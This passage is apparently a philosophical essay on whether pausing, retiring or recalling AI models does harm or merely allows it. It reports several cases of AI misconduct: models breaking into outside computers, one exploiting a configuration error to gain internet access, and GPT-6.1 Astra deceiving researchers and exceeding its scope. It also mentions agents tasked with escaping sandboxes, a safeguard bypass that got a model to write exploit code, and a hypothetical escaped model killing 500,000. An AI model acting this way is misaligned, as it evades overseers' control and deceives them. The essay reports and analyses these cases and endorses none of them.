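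The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, is not persuaded by the prospect of a longer life. He finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom could answer that they disagree only about the risk, not about what follows from it. That may be partly true, but it means Bostrom's argument will do little to reassure people who think the danger is very great.

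Bostrom also sees a place for some halts. He distinguishes the time it takes to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, from a deliberate pause between reaching it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can first study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then wait for some months or a few years. He also lists many ways pauses can go wrong. For example, a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, or work may shift to less scrupulous developers. Because of such problems, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

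The tuberculosis laboratory has a similar reason to pause after training and before it announces anything. It can test the finished model then, and no clinic has yet changed its arrangements, so the laboratory learns most from a pause at a time when pausing takes very little away from anyone. This holds only if the laboratory keeps quiet about dates until it has the results.

### The halts of 2026

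The leading AI companies halted work several times in 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' computers. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. At the end of that month Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October after cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

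All three pauses interrupted research, and the models concerned were not yet protecting anyone outside the companies. People who might have benefited from them lost some time. During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February without issuing a new version, and they released one after OpenAI told them about the danger. Any estimate of the losses from a pause should therefore subtract what the staff achieved during it.

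GPT-6.1 Astra was further along. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests it reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

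This was a halt between training and release. The press reported the planned launch and its cancellation together, so few people outside OpenAI are likely to have given up anything because of the plan. Users lost several weeks' use of an improvement on a model that OpenAI had launched earlier in September. It would be hard to argue that this caused a death, let alone that it was murder. Bostrom thinks safety tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results affect what they launch, and this decision met that condition.

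OpenAI's position would be more awkward if the cancelled model had been meant to repair damage caused by its earlier models. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. Suppose one of them needed a new model to find the weaknesses that the agents had exploited. Because OpenAI would have caused the need for aid, McMahan's 1993 rule would not show that shelving the model merely allowed the next break-in. OpenAI wouldn't be obliged to release something unsafe, but it would have a stronger duty to help in another way, such as by paying for engineers.

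Anthropic's latest delay came before the model had been trained, so there was nothing to withdraw. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and human intentions, and that Anthropic's current models remain available. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Smaller-scale research continues, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that more than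 100 employees are moving to safety-related work.

Anthropic's new shareholders probably have the most obvious grounds for disappointment, since the company had gone public only eleven days earlier. They may have a complaint if it should have told them sooner. But a shareholder who expected faster growth has not lost a barrier against harm, and his complaint has little to do with whether Anthropic harmed the people its models might have helped.

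KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes a passage in which Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. He has warned that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. That seems reasonable, but a delay extended several times can become a cancellation without anyone announcing one. Companies and clinics waiting for a model need to know when to make other plans. A developer that halts a project could help them by saying what would make it start again and by what date it will decide.

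## Judging the retirement of an AI service and the recall of a released model

Suppose the tuberculosis laboratory's tests go well and it releases the model. Two years later, hospitals in several countries use it to read chest scans, and the laboratory wants to stop supporting it. The model now prevents harm every day, so the laboratory cannot say that the aid had not yet begun to work, as it could have if it had cancelled the release. How to judge this decision depends mainly on what the model still needs from the laboratory, which depends on how the laboratory released it.

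### One model in three forms

A hospital could use the model in three ways. It could send each scan over a network to the laboratory's computers, which return a result. It could pay for a licence and install a copy on its own computers. Or, if the laboratory had published the model as open weights, the hospital could download it free of charge and run it itself. The software might be identical in all three cases, and patients would notice no difference.

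Hosted and downloaded models get the same verdicts as in the six-clinic trial. A laboratory that switches off a hosted model allows the missed diagnoses that follow. A downloaded copy, like a pacemaker with years left in its battery, needs nothing more from the laboratory, so the laboratory would do harm by disabling it.

The licensed copy is harder to classify, because the hospital holds it but the laboratory still owns the software. McMahan's two explanations of the respirator case give different answers here. If the drain on the provider is what matters, the copy is self-sustaining, since leaving it running takes nothing from the laboratory, and revoking the licence does harm. If ownership is enough, the laboratory could say that the hospital is like the guest in the rich woman's mansion.

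The hospital's argument is stronger while its licence lasts. It has paid for the remaining time, like the patient who rents a respirator, so on Woollard's account the laboratory does harm if it revokes the licence early. If the laboratory declines to renew the licence after the term ends, it merely stops helping.

Some commercial programs periodically contact their maker's server and stop working if they get no reply. If the laboratory built such a check into the model and then turned the server off, it might argue that the copy still needed its help. But the copy needs the reply only because the laboratory designed it that way. McMahan's 1993 rule doesn't cover a remover who caused the need for aid, so a maker can't turn doing harm into allowing harm by adding a licence check. The check is easier to defend if it only enforces an end date that the hospital agreed to.

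Ending updates seems the mildest step because every copy keeps working. The laboratory stops providing something new, which usually only allows harm rather than causing it. But suppose hospitals buy a new kind of scanner and the old model misreads its images, reporting healthy lungs in patients who have tuberculosis. Some of those patients are now worse off than if a radiologist had read their scans, and the laboratory's own product is the cause. A laboratory that knows this and keeps quiet is in a position like that of the woman who can still warn someone about the teapot she has poisoned, although the laboratory meant no harm. It needn't repair the model forever, but a warning takes very little effort.

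The table gives the verdicts on the laboratory. In every case the laboratory also does harm to the extent that people gave up other protection because of the model and it stops too abruptly for them to get that protection back.

| What the laboratory does | Hosted model | Copy installed under licence | Open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends access or supply | Allows harm | Refuses new aid to new customers, and existing copies go on working | Refuses new aid to people who have not yet downloaded it |
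| Ends updates | Allows harm | Allows harm, unless the hospital has paid for updates | Allows harm |
| Revokes the licence | Allows harm, as when it ends access, but the verdict is disputed if the hospital has paid ahead | Does harm during the agreed term, allows harm by not renewing | Does harm to users who obey, if the terms permit revocation at all |
| Disables copies remotely | Not possible, as users hold no copy | Does harm | Does harm, in the rare case where it is possible |

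### Closing a download page

A laboratory may close a model's download page or disable existing copies for the same reason, to take the model out of use. Closing the page leaves the model with every hospital that already has it. A hospital that planned to download it later loses only something the laboratory had been willing to give, much like a clinic waiting for a release that the developer cancels. Disabling a copy takes a working barrier against harm away from a hospital that already holds the copy and runs it at its own expense.

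Closing a download page is slightly more serious than this suggests, for two reasons. First, a hospital whose disk fails may need to download the model again, so it may have been relying on the page as a backup. Second, other people may have put up their own copies. If the licence allows this and the laboratory gets a hosting site to delete those copies, it stops other people from helping as well as ending its own help. This is like preventing a poor man from earning money from a third person, which McMahan counts as harming.

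### GPT-4o

The real cases mostly concern hosted models. The table gives the dates, and the notice and replacement that users got.

| Withdrawal | When | Notice | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, first time | 7 August 2025, reversed for all paying users by 12 August | None | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, second time | 13 February 2026 | 15 days | GPT-5.2 and later models |
| GPT-4o from OpenAI's service for developers | Planned for 14 January 2027 | Three months | GPT-6 Luna |
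| Claude Fable 5, from all users | 12 June 2026, reversed on 1 July | None | Anthropic's other models |
| OpenAI's models from the coding tool Cursor | Planned for 12 November 2026, then postponed and dropped | 76 days | The same models, through a developer's own OpenAI account |

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*) when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The older models disappeared from a person's account as soon as that account received GPT-5 (Willison 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Many users objected, and a day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back. When it returned for all paying users, he said they would get "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

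OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own computers at its own expense, so by McMahan's test it was ending its own continuing help. For most people the loss was also small, because GPT-5 replaced the model and developers could still access GPT-4o directly. The users with the strongest complaint had built something on the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the protest that followed, found that about 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks and writing instructions to suit it, and that effort lost its value when the model was withdrawn. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 6.3% expressed both.

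These percentages describe protesters, not users in general. The same is true of Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts on X, which all carried the protesters' hashtag, #keep4o. Wu concludes that a newer version doesn't necessarily replace an older one for the people who use it. That seems right. OpenAI could point to a better model, but that model replaces the old one only for the uses it serves at least as well as the old one did.

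On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now had more of its warmth. That 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people, since Willison put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week in August 2025. The share must also have been higher among those who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

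Fifteen days is hard to describe as plenty of notice, and OpenAI gave its other customers longer. Businesses kept GPT-4o inside their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers will have had three months' notice when they lose access to the last versions of GPT-4o in January 2027, though OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and gave six for GPT-5. In OpenAI's favour, subscribers had known since August that the model might go and had been able to try the newer ones in the meantime. But Altman's promise gave them a reason not to hurry. On McMahan's account, breaking such a promise would make the retirement harder to justify without turning it into a case of doing harm.

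OpenAI also had a reason to retire GPT-4o that it didn't stress in January. It had already acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A provider may stop offering something because it is bad for some of the people who want it, and that is a much better reason than low demand. It is also a reason to stop carefully, because the people most attached to the model will find its loss hardest.

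### Companion apps

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. In September 2023 the developer of one such app, Soulmate, shut it down. The researcher Banks collected written answers from 58 of its users around the time of the shutdown. Most described a complex emotional loss, often as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study and covers 30 occasions, across 19 platforms, between February 2023 and May 2026 on which a company closed, restricted or changed a companion that people were already using.

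For each event, the study measured how much anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness, grief and suicidal feeling people expressed on Reddit before and after the change. It compared later posts with what the earlier trend would predict, using other communities to account for changes unrelated to the app. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately. Several of these effects were worse where the change broke off the relationship more completely and where the company gave people less help, such as letting them export their data.

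The result should worry companies, but it doesn't show how many people came to harm. Do and colleagues measured what communities wrote, and upset people may have written more. They also left out changes that drew no documented complaints, unless the companion had disappeared altogether, which probably makes the average effect look larger than it would for all changes. The study is still the widest evidence on the subject, and its finding about expressions of suicidal feeling is enough reason by itself to plan a shutdown carefully.

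Only some of this distress may count as harm that the company does. If a lonely man was just as lonely before he used a companion app, the company that closes it has allowed him to return to his earlier state. His grief is new, however, and resembles the shock that kills the patient whose body has adapted to a drug, since he wouldn't have suffered it if the company had never offered him the app. He may also end up lonelier than when he began if he stopped seeing friends because he had the companion. Do and colleagues cite research linking heavier chatbot use with greater loneliness and less social contact, though it's unclear how far the chatbots caused either.

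Ordinary disappointment at losing a product doesn't count as reliance, but *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) suggests that losing a companion goes deeper. People expected to mourn an AI companion more than any other technology or brand in the study, and only a pet more than the companion. The study also examined an update that removed erotic role-play from the companion app Replika. Users mourned even though the app stayed open, apparently because they felt that their companion had become someone else. When a company sells attachment, it can hardly dismiss its users' attachment as a side effect.

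These considerations don't oblige the company to run the app for ever, which might only deepen the attachment, but they do affect how it should stop. Do and colleagues report an experiment by Kim and others in which people felt less loss at the end of an immersive conversation with an AI if they had been warned, particularly if they were strongly attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people who thought a change might be reversible got stuck trying to undo it, while those who ended the relationship themselves had more sense of closure. If that is right, restoring a companion for an indefinite period, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, may be less kind than it seems. A fixed end date would let people end the relationship themselves.

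Users may own only part of the aid they receive, as with Moxie, a robot that talked with children. Families bought the robots, but the robots needed servers run by their maker, Embodied, to hold a conversation. When Embodied closed at the end of 2024, it didn't take back the robots. It only stopped supplying the servers, but it had sold a product that it knew would stop working without them. It later offered software that let technically able owners run a substitute server. That seems the right kind of remedy because it lets the aid continue without its provider, but it suits a talking toy better than a model that could do damage if misused.

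### Cursor

After Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. It set the cut-off as late as the contract allowed, but withheld future models from Cursor immediately.

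OpenAI was plainly ending its own aid, and neither SpaceX nor Cursor had a claim to it that outlasted the contract. Withholding future models was milder, since Cursor never had them. As OpenAI acknowledged, the people most affected were the developers who used its models through Cursor, and they had broken no contract. But they stood to lose only a convenience, because they could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

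OpenAI extended access when the cut-off date arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which by then had renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections governing how people may use the models and their output. A developer who had moved to another tool in September had the trouble of switching for a withdrawal that did not happen. Notice can cause losses when a provider is partly bargaining. Giving notice is still far better than silence, but a provider that hopes for a settlement should tell users, so they can wait if they prefer.

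### Claude Fable 5

The provider made the decision in the GPT-4o and Cursor cases, but the suspension of Claude Fable 5 began with a government order. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to trusted security organisations. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone the same day.

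According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

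By McMahan's first question, the government did harm to any foreign users who suffered from the loss, since it provided none of the aid and Anthropic objected to the order. The case of American users is less obvious, because the order didn't cover them and Anthropic stopped serving them only because it couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. Anthropic arguably withdrew its own aid from them, but the government had left it no lawful way to keep serving them that it could carry out in time. Most people would probably hold the government responsible for both losses.

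The recall probably did little harm. The model had been available for only three days, so few people can have given up much for it, and all of Anthropic's other models still worked. The same order a year later would have been far more serious, because hospitals and banks might have built their routines on the model by then. This gives governments a reason to examine models before release, and Anthropic has since agreed to let American officials do so more fully. The model's return within three weeks, without any deaths, would therefore be a poor argument for sudden orders in general.

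### Weights that people already hold

Anthropic called the order a recall, but its users had never had copies of the model, so they had nothing to return. Open-weight models are different because people can download them. In late October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try out its models. Google said that Gemma was meant for developers and that non-developers had been using it to ask factual questions.

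Google closed only one way of reaching a hosted copy, a narrower step than the headlines suggested. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download the parameters. Copies that people had already downloaded kept working, including any that might generate the accusation again. Google therefore took nothing from people who ran Gemma themselves, but it also did nothing to protect Blackburn from the output of their copies.

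In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then took them down about a day later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then other people had copies, and some put them back online. Microsoft had published the model under the Apache licence, which is irrevocable, so those people were allowed to repost it.

Some open-weight licences can be revoked. Google's 2025 terms for Gemma let it end the agreement with a user who broke them, and required that user to delete every copy. A user who obeyed would lose working aid, but Google could reasonably say the user had forfeited it. Revoking a licence from users who have kept to its terms is much harder to justify, and in practice only the conscientious ones would delete their copies.

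### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

The EU AI Act of 2024 roughly defines withdrawal as any measure aimed at keeping an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as any measure aimed at getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Deployers are people or organisations that use the system, except those who use it for personal, non-professional purposes.

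The legal distinction between withdrawal and recall is close to the philosophical one. A maker who closes a download page withdraws the model and refuses new aid, while a maker who disables a hospital's copy recalls it and removes a barrier. But the legal test is whether the system has reached its users, and McMahan's is whether it still needs its provider. The two tests give different results for hosted models. Switching off a hospital's access to one disables the use of a system the hospital already has, so it appears to be a recall in law, but on McMahan's test the maker merely stops helping. The legal definition therefore gave Anthropic some reason to call the Fable suspension a recall.

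Read literally, the definition also excludes the people Do and colleagues studied, because someone who talks to a companion app at home is not a deployer. Ending updates is neither withdrawal nor recall. Because both definitions depend on a measure's aim, a request that users delete their copies could count as a recall even if hardly anyone complied.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is not entirely clear what recalling a model would require, particularly one that thousands of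 people have downloaded.

The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used it to take any model off the market. The closest real example is the American order against Fable 5, which was issued under export control law with no dialogue beforehand. If the Commission does order a recall, it will, like the American government, need a justification for doing harm. A serious danger to others can justify a recall, but legal power alone cannot.

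### When some users defend and others attack

People have to find a weakness in software before they can fix it or exploit it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to look for weaknesses in its own computer systems, and criminals use the same model on other people's. If the maker withdraws the model from everyone to stop the criminals, the hospital may miss a flaw that the model would have found, and someone may break in through it.

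A maker that hosts the model allows that break-in, so it has a good reason to stop. It also seldom has to choose between serving everybody and serving nobody. In August 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI offered approved defenders two tiers of access to its security models, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often than before, so programmers doing ordinary repairs are slightly affected.

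Giving only some users access is unfair in its own way. The American government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations four days before it lifted the order, while defenders elsewhere waited. A hospital in Lyon needs to find its security weaknesses as much as one in Boston does. OpenAI plans to retire an experimental security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in February 2027, and recommends replacing it with "the most capable cyber model available to you". For a defender whom OpenAI hasn't approved, that may be a much weaker model.

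If the hospital runs its own licensed copy, the maker does harm by disabling it, and the hospital can fairly object that it's losing its copy because of what criminals did with others. If the maker can identify the copies that people are misusing, it would do better to disable only those. Where it can't, and the danger is grave, disabling them all may still be justified, but the maker owes the hospital something for the loss, such as an engineer to do the checks that the model used to do.

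With open weights, a recall aimed at attackers is nearly useless. The hospital would obey and lose its protection while the criminals kept their copies, so the recall might leave the hospital in more danger than if the maker had done nothing. A recall would work much better if the tuberculosis model turned out to miss the disease in children, because every hospital would want to know and none would have a reason to keep the faulty copy. A maker of open weights can therefore expect a recall to help with mistakes that users want to avoid, but against misuse it can do more for the hospital by telling it which weaknesses the model finds, so that the hospital can repair them before criminals exploit them.

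## Weighing a withdrawal against the danger of continuing

Whether a halt does harm or merely allows it doesn't determine whether the halt is right. In both cases, the laboratory has to compare the people it would stop helping with the people it would endanger by continuing. A short calculation shows when the distinction between doing and allowing harm affects that comparison.

Let B be the number of people who will die if the laboratory halts but would live if it carried on. Let H be the expected number of deaths among other people if it carries on, which is the chance of a disaster times the number of people it would kill. Let k be the weight of harm done relative to harm allowed, so someone who thinks doing harm takes three times as much to justify as allowing it sets k at 3. Assume for now that if the laboratory carries on and disaster follows, it has done that harm rather than allowed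 it.

If the halt only allows harm, the laboratory should halt when k × H is greater than B. If the halt does harm too, k applies to both sides and cancels out, so the laboratory should halt only when H is greater than B. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore changes the decision only when H is between B/k and B.

### Some invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory's general-purpose model helps doctors save 1,000 people a year. There is a small chance that the model will escape the laboratory's control during the year and shut down power and water supplies, killing 500,000 people. In the table, k is 3.

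| Chance of the disaster | H | If halting allows harm (3 × H against 1,000) | If halting does harm (H against 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 150, so continue | 50, so continue |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,500, so halt | 500, so continue |
| 1% | 5,000 | 15,000, so halt | 5,000, so halt |

With these numbers, the classification matters only if the chance is between about 0.07% and 0.2%. If k were 10, the range would be 0.02% to 0.2%, which is still fairly narrow given how poorly anyone can estimate such a chance. With k at 3, an engineer who puts the chance at 0.05% should continue and one who puts it at 0.5% should halt, whatever either of them thinks about the difference between doing and allowing harm. The laboratory will probably gain more by improving its estimate of the danger than by refining its classification.

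### Why many defenders reject a fixed weight

Many philosophers who accept the doctrine of doing and allowing would reject this calculation, partly because a weight of 3 would let someone kill one person to save four. As Quinn argues in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, if others may kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he would lose, his body in effect belongs to the community. Multiplying his loss by three raises the gain needed to justify killing him, but it still gives him no say over his body.

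No single weight fits the standard cases either. Foot's judge may not have an innocent man executed to save five hostages, so k would have to be at least 5. But most people think the bystander in Judith Jarvis Thomson's case may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, which would make k less than 5. Thomson later changed her mind, arguing that few bystanders would turn the trolley onto themselves, and that someone who wouldn't is not entitled to turn it onto a stranger. Frances Kamm thinks the bystander may turn it, but says he clearly may not turn it from five people onto five others, so the distinction still matters. She explains these judgments by arguing that the same feature can matter differently in different contexts.

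A fixed weight would also treat killings as something to minimise. If killing were just three times as bad as letting die, a person ought to commit one murder to prevent two. In *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist* (2017), Woollard argues that we need the distinction between respecting a value and promoting it even to state a theory on which the right act is not always the one with the best results. Respecting life means not killing, even where a killing would lead to fewer killings. Bruns (2021) describes a remaining difficulty. Defenders of the rule against killing have to base it on something that fewer deaths would not serve, yet when a great many people face severe harm, it can seem wrong to care about anything except reducing that harm. This difficulty is hard to dismiss with 500,000 lives at risk.

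On a strict view of this kind, the laboratory might have to halt even at a 0.01% chance, because the 500,000 people never agreed to the risk. On that view, the classification matters whenever H is below B, not just in a narrow range.

It is far from clear, though, that the doctrine treats a small chance of killing like a killing. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that everything we do may have unforeseeable harmful effects in the distant future, so the doctrine seems to require us to do as little as possible. The calculation has the same problem. If carrying on had remote effects that would cause 100,000 deaths and save 100,000 other people, one might expect them to cancel out. But giving the deaths a weight of 3 makes the comparison 300,000 against 100,000, and the laboratory would have to halt almost anything.

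The philosopher Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when it increases somebody's risk, judged in advance. Suppose the model helps only the 500,000 people the disaster would kill. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the model saves 1 in 500 of them. If the benefit is evenly spread, everyone is safer with the model, and on Unruh's view carrying on needs no special justification. Carrying on does need special justification if the patients live in one country and the people at risk in another. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh counts the offsetting of risks among the challenges that the doctrine of doing and allowing harm has to meet.

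The calculation also leaves out what the laboratory would lose by continuing. According to Blair, Woollard states the doctrine in terms of how large a personal loss would permit someone to allow a harm. A company may usually close a free service to avoid bankruptcy, but it may not keep a dangerous product on sale for the same reason.

### A danger of the developer's own making

The assumption that continuing does harm is most plausible for a hosted model, because the laboratory's computers are running the model when the harm occurs. It is less plausible for copies that other people already hold. A laboratory that leaves those copies alone is more like the woman with the poisoned teapot, who isn't poisoning anyone now but can still warn people.

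Jason Hanna's verdicts put her silence somewhere between doing harm and merely allowing it. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, classes it as allowing harm, but as harder to justify than usual because people have special obligations to those they have put at risk. If harm done counts 3 and harm merely allowed counts 1, harm that a laboratory lets its earlier release do might count 2. Disabling the copies would do harm to the users, so the laboratory should do it only if that would prevent more than 1.5 times as much harm. If 1,000 users would die, disabling the copies would have to prevent more than 1,500 deaths. For an outsider who had no part in the release, such as a regulator, it would have to prevent more than 3,000. The developer therefore has more reason than anyone else to recall its own model.

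Like the earlier weights, these do not capture every judgement. Hanna thinks the poisoner is not permitted to drive over one unconscious person to warn five people, although 2 × 5 is more than 3 × 1.

Ingmar Persson first presented such cases as a paradox, in which the doctrine both permits and forbids the poisoner to let her victim die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* answers that most defenders contrast doing harm with merely allowing it, so their view doesn't settle her case. But Persson also asks why anyone should care more about violating people's rights herself than about others violating them, and he suspects that this concern is "repulsive moral self-indulgence". A company seems open to this charge if it spends heavily on containing its own model when the same money would protect more people from a competitor's model.

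One answer is that people have to make amends to those they have wronged. Hanna rejects it, using the example of a violent sleepwalker who could buy an expensive cure. It seems that she ought to buy it even if donating the money would prevent more harm, yet she has not wronged anybody. Unruh replies that we also have obligations to people we can foresee wronging. Someone who tends to drive home drunk ought to book a taxi, even if the fare could have saved a life. If Unruh is right, a developer that expects its next model to be dangerous should pay for safeguards without first showing that the money could do no more good elsewhere.

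Unruh thinks institutions can also let themselves do harm, because a government can remain the same agent after its members change. So a laboratory's new managers can't disown a model that their predecessors released.

A company might say instead that its model did something nobody asked it to do. Persson imagines a woman who feels a spasm coming in her trigger finger and could suppress it. He thinks it cannot matter whether such a twitch is internal or external to us. Woollard disagrees, because she thinks people have a special responsibility for what their bodies do. Her reply doesn't obviously extend to a company and its software, but the company has a weaker excuse than the woman, since it chose to switch the model on.

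Hanna's case Two Buttons is harder. An agent has started something that will kill five people. She presses a button that will save them but kill one other person. A second button would undo the first, so that the one would live and the five would die. Hanna thinks defenders of the doctrine would have to tell the agent to press the second button, because it would be odd to forbid her to start the process that will kill the one and then let her leave it running. Unruh suggests that the five are now safe, and that the agent may not put them in danger again. A developer could face this choice if its first model exposed weaknesses in hospitals' computers and a second model, released to protect them, turned out to endanger someone else. If Unruh's suggestion is right, the developer can't treat withdrawing the second model as simply going back to where it started.

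Unruh adds a third button, which the agent could press beforehand to disable the second. If we ought to undo wrong decisions when we can, it seems equally plausible that we ought not to make ourselves unable to undo them. A developer that publishes a model's weights comes close to making its release impossible to undo, which is a reason to host a new model before publishing its weights.

The special obligation also seems to weaken as the danger becomes less certain. Unruh imagines a poisoner who isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either hurry back to pour it away or save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks she may go back even if she is only 75% sure that it was arsenic. Few people would say the same at 0.1%, so the example helps justify stopping much more for a developer with good evidence of danger than for one who fears a remote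 possibility.

### Aid that endangers the person it helps

Sometimes the person at risk is the one receiving the aid. Persson and Savulescu's *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* describes such a case, called Allergy. A patient will soon lose consciousness and die unless doctors start a machine that regularly gives him a drug. The drug carries a small risk of a fatal allergic reaction, and he has one. If the doctors leave the machine on, the reaction will kill him just when he would otherwise have lost consciousness. If they switch it off, he will die of his disease at about the same time.

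If the doctors leave the machine on, they will have killed the patient, because they started the drug. If they switch it off, then on McMahan's account they only let him die. But Persson and Savulescu think the doctors should leave it on if he would be even slightly better off that way and wants it on for that reason. They conclude, as they do from Shock, that killing need not be harder to justify than letting die.

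A narrower conclusion seems enough. The right Quinn defends protects a person's say over his body, so it has to be a right not to be harmed against one's wishes. The patient in Allergy can waive it. When aid endangers only recipients who understand the risk, a laboratory can drop k from the calculation and largely leave the choice to them. An adult might reasonably keep using a model that sometimes misreads X-rays if the alternative is no reading at all. A user's choice is less reliable when the aid affects his judgement, as a companion chatbot may do if it encourages his delusions. Strangers whom a model endangers have not waived the right, so k still applies to them.

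### Aid supplied at other people's risk

A hospital that has paid for a year's use of a model can ask the laboratory for its money back and for help finding a replacement, but its payment doesn't give the laboratory the right to go on endangering strangers. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* describes a woman, Maria, who will die unless she gets to hospital soon. Wilfred is stuck in the middle of a narrow bridge on her route, and it seems that she may not run him over. If she were in a taxi, paying the fare wouldn't entitle her to have the driver run him over either.

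This can't hold for every risk. A speeding ambulance endangers pedestrians, but nobody thinks its patient therefore has no claim to it. One explanation is that the pedestrians may need an ambulance one day, so the service lowers their overall risk. This explanation fits Unruh's view.

Temkin points out in *Being Good in a World of Need* that aid groups can also harm bystanders by hiring the best local doctors, engineers and managers away from other parts of the society, and that such effects are easy to overlook and hard to quantify. These harms belong in H, but few people would say that a clinic's patients lose their claim to treatment because another town has lost a doctor. An AI service might have a similar effect if hospitals kept fewer radiologists because of it and patients whose scans it could not read had to wait longer.

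### McMahan's doubt

So far k has been greater than 1. McMahan's doubt about killing one person to save two, quoted on the page *doing and allowing*, amounts to a doubt that k can be as high as 2. If k is less than 2, then k × 500 is less than 1,000, so the laboratory should not halt at a 0.1% chance of disaster, even if halting only allows harm. Whether halting does or allows harm would then matter only for chances between 0.1% and 0.2%.

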